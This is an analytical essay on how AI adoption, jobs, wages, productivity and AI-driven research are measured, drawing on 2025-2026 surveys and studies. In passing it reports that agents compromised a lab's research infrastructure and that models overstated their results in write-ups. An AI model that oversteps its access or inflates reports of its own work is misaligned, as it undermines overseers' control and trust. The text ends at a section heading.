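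The Census Bureau's survey of businesses is the most useful source for tracking the spread of AI use, although its wording keeps changing. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a further change in October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI.

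Between those two changes, the share of firms using AI increased from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. It rose 2.2 points in the first 24 weeks and 5.1 points in the next 22, so adoption was speeding up. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October. A year earlier, a widely shared chart seemed to show AI use declining at large companies, which is a good reason not to conclude much from a plateau of a few months.

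It is also hard to tell from a curve that is still rising where it will level off. Two S-curves, one leveling off at 40 percent of firms and the other at 100 percent, could both pass through 17.3 percent in November 2025 and 24.6 percent in October 2026. They would then reach 31 and 34 percent in August 2027, and 35 and 44 percent in July 2028, so it would take almost two more years of survey data to distinguish them clearly.

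Most of this use is also shallow. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of AI users under 50 had used it daily. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The number of firms using AI could keep climbing for years without any of them applying it to hard tasks.

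### The regulated-sector test

In May 2026, AI Frontiers proposed a test of the friction view. Institutional barriers are permeable if AI use keeps accelerating beyond technology and finance into regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care, but friction is limiting adoption if use levels off where licensing and liability rules apply. AI Frontiers thought the evidence then favoured the sceptics, partly because Census data showed use below 10 percent in most sectors. That figure fits the results of the bureau's old survey question better than those of its new one. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a national rate of 19.8 percent that same month, with 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and about 14 percent in retail.

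A consultancy has compiled the Census figures for health care in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Averaging them over twelve weeks at a time removes much of the noise:

| Twelve weeks to | Health care and social assistance | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 20.7% | 17.9% |
| 19 April 2026 | 20.9% | 18.9% |
| 12 July 2026 | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 25.0% | 23.3% |

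AI use in health care barely changed over the winter, then rose 4.1 points by October, compared with 4.4 for all firms. It is above the national average and has not levelled off, so by AI Frontiers' test, the barriers do not seem to be stopping adoption so far.

The test is weaker than it seems, though, because licensing restricts particular tasks, while the survey counts whole businesses. A clinic that drafts its newsletter with AI counts the same as one that uses AI to read scans. TechTarget reports that under the old question, which was closer to a firm's main work, 8.3 percent of health care firms used AI in 2025, compared with 11.6 percent in finance and 15.1 percent in education. Both health care and finance have risen since then under the broader wording, with finance almost tripling, so the jump in health care is not good evidence that a barrier peculiar to medicine keeps AI in billing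 and out of patient care.

Differences in AI use within health care suggest that the kind of work matters as much as the law. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, even though doctors' offices face considerable licensing and malpractice risk. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a survey in which the largest adjusted gaps in AI use between health care workers and others were in generating ideas and in administrative work, neither of which requires a medical licence. Privacy rules could explain some of this, but nurses and care assistants also spend little of the day at a desk, which could explain some of it too.

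NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places education among the leading sectors nationally in AI adoption, alongside information, professional services and finance. Educational tasks also rose from 9 to 15 percent of Claude.ai chats during 2025, but mostly because people wanted help with coursework or teaching materials. Anthropic notes that when a chat matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, it is unclear whether the teacher spends any less time lecturing. AI may not have changed the work of teaching a classroom of teenagers, which AI Frontiers uses as an example of a hard task. A survey of businesses also provides little information about public schools, where most American teachers work.

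A better test would compare the same business function across sectors. The Census Bureau began asking about AI use in 15 separate functions in November 2025. If regulation is the main obstacle, hospitals should use AI about as much as other firms in finance and human resources, but much less in patient care. If the difficulty of the tasks is the obstacle, unregulated firms should also avoid using AI for work that depends heavily on context.

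### When capability moves faster than use

AI capability has recently grown much faster than adoption. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the share of US firms using AI rose by less than half.

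The index avoids the main weakness of usage data, because users do not choose which projects the agents attempt. The projects are also harder, in Acemoglu's sense, than transcribing audio, because people have to judge the finished work. A rise this large would be surprising if AI were still limited to easy tasks. It therefore suggests that AI can do increasingly hard tasks that people can do remotely on a computer, but it provides no evidence about work such as nursing or plumbing.

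Slow adoption alongside rapid progress fits the friction view, but much of the friction is organisational rather than legal. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said its most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* similarly suggests that knowing why some workers adopt AI and others do not may matter as much as knowing what AI can do.

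Sensible caution may also explain some of the delay. A client who cannot tell in advance which projects AI will fail has to check every result. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 and the AI costs almost nothing. Trying AI first saves money only if checking its work costs less than the fee times the AI's success rate. That limit is $12.50 at a 2.5 percent success rate, which would rarely cover a proper review, and about $206 at 41.3 percent, which often would. For most of 2025 and 2026, clients therefore had good reason not to use AI for whole projects, even without institutional barriers.

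Freelance markets could now provide a cleaner test than hospitals, because few freelance projects require a licence and a client can switch to AI without reorganising a company. If regulation and reorganisation are mainly what slows adoption, freelance clients should start handing whole projects to AI well before large firms do. If they still hire people for projects that agents complete well in tests, the index probably leaves out something that clients value.

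## Whether AI use shows up in jobs, wages and productivity

When firms hand tasks to AI, they need less human work on those tasks. The simplest prediction, called displacement, is that workers lose pay or jobs in exposed occupations, meaning those with many tasks that AI can speed up or take over. Task accounting allows for this, as long as the losses stay within a few occupations. But even the standard task model leaves the effect on wages uncertain, because cheaper production also raises demand for other work.

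In bottleneck models, pay can rise at first. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one botched task spoils the result. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Imas sets out the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

Suppose a job has four tasks, output is the product of their qualities, and the worker does each task at quality 1, with quality proportional to the time spent. If AI does two of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend twice as long on the other two, and output becomes θ² × 2². Output rises as long as AI's work is more than half as good as the worker's original work. If AI does all four tasks, output is θ⁴ and no worker is paid. The assumption that twice the time doubles quality is optimistic, since spending a second hour checking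 a bank statement that already balances doesn't improve it.

Imas adds that firms have the strongest reason to automate a job's last remaining task, because they save the whole wage only once that task is automated. So a job could become more valuable until shortly before it disappears.

In Korinek and Suh's model of rapid automation (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), wages across the whole economy show the same rise and fall. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model (*Data-Driven Automation*, 2026), growth explodes while long-run wages stagnate. Higher pay for exposed workers today would therefore fit forecasts of either slow or explosive growth.

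### One job with half its tasks automated

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. If AI removes the tasks that need training, more people can do what is left, so pay falls and employment rises. If it removes the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so pay rises and fewer people qualify.

They test this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly the easier part of their job. Their typical real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost more of their expert tasks. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

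For a worked example, take a clerk who earns $24 an hour and divides the day equally between entering invoices, filing receipts, reconciling accounts and settling disputed bills. Anyone can do the first two tasks, and people without training earn $16. AI then does two of the four tasks at almost no cost, so each clerk can handle twice as many accounts. Assume that clerks receive all the revenue, that nobody new can train quickly, and that clerks leave if their pay drops below $16. The outcome also depends on the price elasticity of demand:

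| Tasks AI takes over | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and receipts | Pay rises to $30, jobs unchanged | Pay falls to $16, 13% fewer jobs |
| Reconciling and disputes | Pay falls to $16, 2.6 times as many jobs | Pay falls to $16, 13% fewer jobs |

Task coverage is 50 percent in all four cases. Provider logs can show which tasks AI does, and a researcher could rate how much training each task needs, but the logs don't measure demand for reconciled accounts. The researcher therefore can't predict from coverage alone whether an occupation's pay will rise.

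### Danish workers who use chatbots

The most detailed study of people who use AI finds almost no effect on their pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and customer support. They linked the answers to monthly official records of earnings and hours, then compared how these had changed for users and non-users since the release of ChatGPT.

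Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. After adjusting for this, the researchers ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours. They also detected no change among daily users or people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

Rigid wages are unlikely to explain all of this, since most of these workers negotiate with their employers every year. However, chatbot users were more likely to move into a new occupation, often a better-paid one, but too few moved to affect average earnings.

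The records end in December 2024, so they cover chatbot use but little of the later use of AI agents. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that was the same for both groups.

### Young workers in American payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and compares employment with its level in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

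The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and base pay has hardly changed. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, and the study finds no similar decline in those where people use it mainly for assistance.

These results matter more for young graduates than for the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs amount to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in it. A Federal Reserve paper by Carollo and colleagues similarly finds some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but small and mixed effects overall.

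It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as descriptive, and they report several reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed ones early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. Only the last 17 points took them below their earlier position.
- Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 to 9 points. Graduates may have had separate problems, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
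- Between 2022 and 2024, the decline was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is also consistent with no decline at all.

The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a decline of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration. The payroll sample may therefore represent office work fairly well but the country as a whole poorly.

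### Why the studies conflict

Although their headline results differ, the Danish and American studies both find that early-career employment has fallen in exposed occupations. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find that hiring changed by the same amount at workplaces that encouraged AI use and workplaces that did not, so the firms that adopted chatbots do not explain the decline.

That is considerable evidence against the idea that chatbots had directly replaced young Danish workers by the end of 2024, but AI could still be responsible in two ways. Firms might hire fewer trainees because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. Or firms that use AI might keep their trainees and take customers from rivals, which then hire fewer trainees. In both cases, young people would lose opportunities, but the data would show no difference between firms that use AI and firms that don't.

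The American payroll data cannot settle this, because ADP's records do not identify the firms. The closest available comparison is between states, and the decline for exposed young workers is steepest where people use Claude most. But those states also differ from the rest in many other ways, including how much they depend on the technology industry.

Other studies from 2026 disagree partly because they measure different things. Johnston and Makridis find that employment grew in exposed sectors up to 2024, while Tucker finds that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release, although some of that trend may have started earlier (both discussed in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Both could be right, since a sector can grow while hiring fewer early-career workers. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic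 Accounts*, instead find a shift towards younger workers, but the result is less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

Lambert and Schindler studied job postings and online professional profiles and attribute much of the apparent AI effect to remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about causes, but the decline in young people's office employment is well documented.

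None of the theories predicts exactly this combination of fewer young workers and flat pay. Displacement could explain the drop in young workers. So could Autor and Thompson's account, if AI is removing the easier tasks that beginners used to do, but it also predicts higher pay for those who remain. Pay may be flat only because it adjusts slowly. The absence of widespread job losses is evidence that a rapid wave of full automation has not begun, but small effects at this stage are consistent with every theory.

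### The wage-gap test

An AI Frontiers article proposes using pay to test whether AI is taking on harder tasks. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining and relicensing could explain as AI spreads, AI is probably taking over work that used to be scarce. In May 2026, the article reported that the gaps were not shrinking.

Shrinking gaps would be weak evidence, because several other things could cause them:

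- **Help for beginners.** AI can raise the output of less skilled people on easy tasks. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a trial with 1,174 Argentine adults in which an AI assistant closed about three quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education.
- **Demand for physical work.** Building data centres could raise electricians' pay without AI doing any of their work.
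- **Labour policy and shortages.** A higher minimum wage or a shortage of care workers would raise pay at the bottom.

Gaps that stay wide are not strong evidence for the sceptics either. If AI takes over the easier half of a lawyer's job, the lawyer's pay may rise, and might keep rising as AI takes on somewhat harder tasks. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) finds that inequality often falls and then rises as automation improves, so the same gap could appear at two very different stages of automation.

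Average pay can also mislead when firms stop hiring beginners. Suppose that 20 percent of a company's programmers are juniors earning $80,000 and the rest earn $140,000. If the juniors' share falls to 16 percent, average pay rises by 1.9 percent although nobody has had a raise. Programmers' pay would seem to be pulling ahead of nurses' pay, even though it had become harder to start a career in programming.

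A better test would track starting pay and employment together for people with the same experience. If AI takes over an occupation's expert tasks, pay should fall while less qualified people enter the occupation, as happened with inventory clerks. If demand for the occupation has dropped instead, pay and employment should fall together. Finding the first pattern in law or medicine would be much better evidence that AI had reached hard tasks than finding a narrower gap between lawyers and nurses.

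### Why large speedups have produced small totals

Trials often find that AI speeds up a task by a quarter or more, yet Carollo and colleagues think its effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Imas is more optimistic and sees signs of AI's effect in the revised data published in early 2026.

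Much of the difference arises because AI still does little of the economy's work. The earlier calculation from Claude records implies a gain of at most about a tenth of a percentage point a year, which national statistics could not reliably detect. It is harder to explain why gains are also difficult to find among firms that do use AI. More than 80 percent of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. There are four main explanations.

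Bottlenecks inside a firm can keep the time AI saves from raising output. If programmers spend a third of their week writing code and AI doubles their speed at it, they could finish 20 percent more projects. But if each project then needs approval from a reviewer who already has a full workload, the firm finishes no more than before.

In the productivity J-curve, an idea from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, measured productivity first dips and later climbs because statisticians do not count some investment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, while the other 95 each produce 3 percent more. Measured output falls by about 2 percent, even though the firm is building something valuable. Imas reports that counting such investment related to computers and software raises the level of total factor productivity 15.9 percent above official figures.

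Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, emphasises the work of checking AI's output, which he calls a "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, AI can make plausible mistakes that only an expert would notice. Frey contrasts customer support, where answers are easy to evaluate and AI made staff more productive, with a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. That trial had only 16 participants and used tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about current AI. The participants believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

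Finally, the gains may exist but go unrecorded. Highfill and Samuels note that the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. The accounts also often miss improvements in quality. Imas summarises a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, in which AI reduced the number of scan readings by 44 percent and led doctors to find 29 percent more cancers. A statistician who counted only screenings would record the saved labour but not the extra cancers.

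The Danish survey offers some evidence on the first three. About 85 percent of users said they put saved time into other tasks, so most of it did not turn into leisure. Of the new tasks AI created, 35 percent involved checking its output or complying with rules, and 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. But even where employers promoted chatbots, fewer than a fifth of users reported any new tasks. Checking and reorganisation therefore take up some of the time saved, but probably not most of it, unless workers see routine checking as part of their old job and so don't report it as a new task.

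The explanations differ in what would make measured productivity rise:

| Explanation | Where the saved time goes | What would raise measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | Waiting, or less valuable tasks | More people or better tools at the slowest step |
| J-curve | Training and reorganisation | Time, even if AI stops improving |
| Checking costs | Reviewing AI's work | More reliable AI, or cheaper ways to test its output |
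| Mismeasurement | Better work that statistics miss | A change in what statisticians count |

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by studying insurance offices that introduce the same AI system at different dates, ideally in random order. They would record how many claims each office settled correctly per hour of staff time, including time spent on training and checking. If the J-curve is the main explanation, offices that started two years earlier should be well ahead of recent starters. If checking is the main obstacle, early starters should have little advantage, and staff should still spend much of the day reviewing the AI's work. If the problem is a bottleneck, claims should pile up at one step, and adding staff there should raise the office's productivity. If the problem is mismeasurement, correctly settled claims per hour would already have risen at every office using AI,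 while the official productivity figures for insurance stayed flat.

The Danish records cannot be used for this test because their financial data on firms stop in 2022. The answer matters for the long-run forecasts because the J-curve is the only one of the four under which the AI that firms already have will produce much larger measured gains without further changes.

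## Whether research output grows with computing power or with researchers

The gains in jobs and firms come from doing existing work with less labour. Explosive growth through ideas requires a further change. New discoveries have so far depended on how many people look for them, but a laboratory whose AI systems can do research could add researchers by buying chips. AI Frontiers puts the threshold at the point where research output grows with spending on computing rather than with head count. That can be written as a relation to measure:

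growth in research output = c × growth in computing + h × growth in staff − d

where

- research output is the amount of useful progress made in a year;
- c is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more computing with the same staff;
- h is the percentage rise from 1 percent more staff with the same computing;
- d is the yearly decline as the easier ideas run out.

If output follows computing, c is large, h is close to zero, and c stays large as computing per researcher multiplies. Computing has always helped scientists, so c is above zero even where machines can't replace them. But as long as people remain essential, each doubling of computing per researcher adds less to output than the last, so c shrinks.

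Estimating c and h requires several years of records from the same research groups, covering their results, their staff, the computing they use for experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers. The two kinds of computing need separate records because only the second adds researchers. Staff and computing usually grow together, so the most useful groups are those where only one changed.

Few of these data are public. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. One public measure of output is the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.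 Staff and computing both grew in that period, so the figure does not show which caused the progress.

### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the inputs. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) put the work of its agents at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but AI may not be the reason, because the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

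A second report with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) for November, covers results as well as use. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that the agents' success varied by type of task. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

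Unevenness like this is an early sign of a bottleneck. If a project's human hours were split equally between these two kinds of work, and checking the agents' output took no time, people would be left with 48 percent of the original hours and could finish about twice as many projects. Inference code would then take up 78 percent of their time instead of half. Even if agents succeeded at all of the monitoring work, the speedup would be only 2.7-fold. A tenfold speedup would also require them to succeed at 80 percent of the inference code.

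In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are complements, running more copies of an agent that already monitors well adds little to research output.

However, a gap in success rates between tasks at one date may not last. The overall success rate doubled in seven months, and if success at the worst tasks is rising as fast as the average, those tasks are only a temporary obstacle. The theories differ on the trend in the weakest category, so that trend is more informative than another rise in the average. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rates may be a poor guide to the work they keep for themselves.

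OpenAI may already have the records for a better test. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down a service used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply. Restrictions in August cut the computing allocated to one class of models by 59 percent in a week, though researchers moved most of that computing to other models. Comparing the results of affected and unaffected teams would give a rough estimate of c, since the affected teams lost computing but kept their staff. The comparison would have to allow for changes in how people worked under the restrictions.

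### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Task success is weak evidence of whether AI makes good research decisions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one such decision, the choice of experiments, separately from programming. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The test used eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

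The main measure was how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

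The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. AI is reaching expert-level results sooner, but its progress beyond them is slower. Only progress beyond expert-level results adds to what people know, although faster experiments would also leave time to work on more problems.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented method among 540 of the models' final submissions. This is not clear evidence of a limit on AI, because the human experts did not invent anything either. Of the experts' submissions, 92 percent tuned or combined existing methods, and the other 8 percent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention.

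The test also supplied the problem and a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models' efficiency fell by half or more, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Choosing which problem to work on may be harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing. The margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so it may have done no better than chance.

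Epoch AI tested directly whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That human-designed method has an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated these results in their write-ups, which is a reason not to measure research output by counting the advances that AI reports.

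Epoch AI's comparison sets a high bar for the models. The human method was published because it worked, and the comparison leaves out teams that spent similar sums and found nothing. A typical research group might also have reached only 15 percent. The result covers only one method, and it is better evidence that a few AI runs cannot yet replace a whole research field than that AI is worse than an average researcher.

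Such tests also become outdated quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Records of actual research output would avoid some of that difficulty.

### Can more researchers make up for less computing?

If AI could do everything a human AI researcher does, a company could run a huge number of automated researchers, but they would share its existing chips for experiments. Their value would depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. If the elasticity is above 1, they can make up for scarce computing by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, they wait for chips.

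Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing the companies bought per researcher as computing became cheaper relative to wages. One specification gave an estimate of 2.6 and another gave about zero.

The two answers come from different definitions of computing. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company then buys 400 times as much of it per researcher. Its spending on computing rises 40-fold relative to its spending on researchers' wages, so computing looks like a very good substitute for researchers, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6.

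Now suppose that the company's largest models also need 400 times as much computing to train. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher at the scale of its largest models, even though each one now costs 40 times as much relative to wages. Experiments and researchers therefore look like strict complements, with an elasticity of substitution of zero.

Raw computing power is the better measure if small experiments predict what will work in large models, but the number of large experiments is better if researchers have to test ideas near full scale. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size would not settle which measure is right, because it would give a company a thousand times as many experiments only once, without changing the elasticity. AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

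The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, so they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong. A problem for the first estimate is that companies may have bought more computing because larger models worked better rather than because computing was cheap. The observations also end before AI did much research.

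*TasteVal* offers some support for substitution, since better choices of experiment did save computing. But every experiment ran on one chip, so the benchmark could not test whether the results would carry over to larger models. AI companies could test that by checking how many of the methods that people and AI systems chose in small experiments still helped at a thousand times the scale. If the share of AI's choices that still helped rose with each new generation of AI systems, that would be good evidence against a lasting computing bottleneck.

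### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Even if research output grows with computing power, it may not accelerate, because ideas also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a model that AI progress would keep accelerating, without any growth in staff or computing, if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

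They roughly estimate 9 percent since companies released coding agents, based on reports of how much AI engineers benefit. They think the figure has been rising, so their model does not rule out acceleration soon. But people's estimates of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong, as the trial of experienced programmers showed.

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the 9 percent figure leaves out the gains from choosing better experiments. At the recent rate, each additional point of capability makes experimental computing about 15 percent more productive. When they add this to the model and assume that AI directs all research, acceleration sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and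 not at all if experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so the result that assumes full automation does not describe a leading company today.

Faster AI research also does not necessarily mean faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad ones that the rest of the economy can use. Output in AI research could therefore start to grow with computing power while medicine or construction benefited much less.

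### Mathematics and the laboratory

Of all research fields, mathematics comes closest to needing only thought, and AI's results there are the best evidence that it can produce important new ideas. OpenAI has announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve. In October 2026, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, about how sharply waves can focus.

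These proofs make it hard to treat Epoch AI's result as a general limit on invention. They don't yet show that mathematical output grows in proportion to computing, because we would also need to know how many problems the models attempted and how much computing they used on both failures and successes. Mathematics also has two advantages that most research lacks. People had already identified the important problems, and a computer can check a proof without an experiment.

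A laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. Suppose a drug takes two years to design on a computer and eight years of laboratory work and trials. AI that made the design instant would cut the total from ten years to eight, however many chips it ran on. Better selection of candidates could do more. If AI raised the share that succeed from one in ten to two in ten, the same laboratories would produce twice as many drugs. But selection could raise output to at most ten times its original level, because every candidate would then succeed, and any further increase would require more or faster trials.

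In May 2026, AI Frontiers found little sign of either effect in aggregate data. American patents per researcher showed no obvious upturn and drug approval had not become faster, even though AI had cut the time needed for some protein structure predictions from months to hours. These indicators are weak evidence about current AI because they respond slowly. A drug approved in 2026, for example, entered trials years earlier. OpenAI (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, who leads its science work, sees signs of "a new acceleration phase" in science. He bases this on growing use and early results, and his company sells the tools.

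### Why one model finds almost no research effect

In the Anthropic Institute's model, by Korinek and colleagues, the research channel adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because research receives the same share of GDP as it would have without AI, so when AI makes output 32 percent higher, the research budget is also 32 percent higher. Ideas normally improve productivity by about 1 percent a year, and the larger budget raises that to 1.3 percent at most.

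If the budget stayed that much larger, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent higher. But that would take decades, and most of the extra output arrives after 2027, so by 2030 the increase has reached only the 0.6 percent mentioned earlier. This raises total factor productivity by less than 0.4 percent, because ideas in this model make only labour more productive.

The model therefore treats research as an ordinary buyer of goods and services that AI has made cheaper. AI companies use AI far more heavily than an ordinary buyer does. In the November report, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which is more than American firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey expected to spend per employee in all of 2026. If AI multiplied research effort tenfold across the economy and λ, the return to doing more research at once, were 0.5, ideas would grow by about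 3.2 percent a year instead of 1.3 percent.

Korinek and colleagues also leave out the feedback that matters most to people who expect an explosion. In their model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI or help it take over more tasks. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics that could remove the physical bottlenecks in research. They say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound and that the model cannot produce a research-driven explosion.

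Any gains from AI improving itself enter the model through the scenario's assumptions about how capable AI becomes. If AI research began to grow with computing power, a user would represent this by choosing larger inputs for AI's use in production. The model would then attribute most of the extra output to production, and its research channel could still look small.

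## Aggregate indicators of accelerating growth

If AI makes growth accelerate, through research or through machines that replace workers, the acceleration should eventually appear in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) builds a small growth model that can produce a singularity, which he defines as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. He uses the model to predict which statistics would move and in which direction, giving tests that anyone can repeat as new data arrive.

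### Nordhaus's model

The model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The other is labour, which stands in for everything else. Output grows according to

output growth = capital share × (improvement + accumulation) + labour share × growth in labour

where improvement is how much better each unit of capital gets in a year, and accumulation is the growth in the number of units.

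Suppose that the workforce is constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the capital stock grows by 3 percent a year. Output then grows by 5.2 percent a year if capital's share of income is 40 percent, and by 10.4 percent if it is 80 percent. In the second case the economy has more output to invest, so the capital stock grows faster. Once the stock grows by 15 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent.

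The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole (not σ), because it determines whether capital's share of income rises. If it is above 1, firms replace so much labour with improving capital that capital's share climbs towards 100 percent. If it is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero, and better computers eventually stop mattering for growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, although workers' share of income is approaching zero.

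### Seven tests and a date

Nordhaus applied one test to consumer spending and six to production, using American data up to about 2014:

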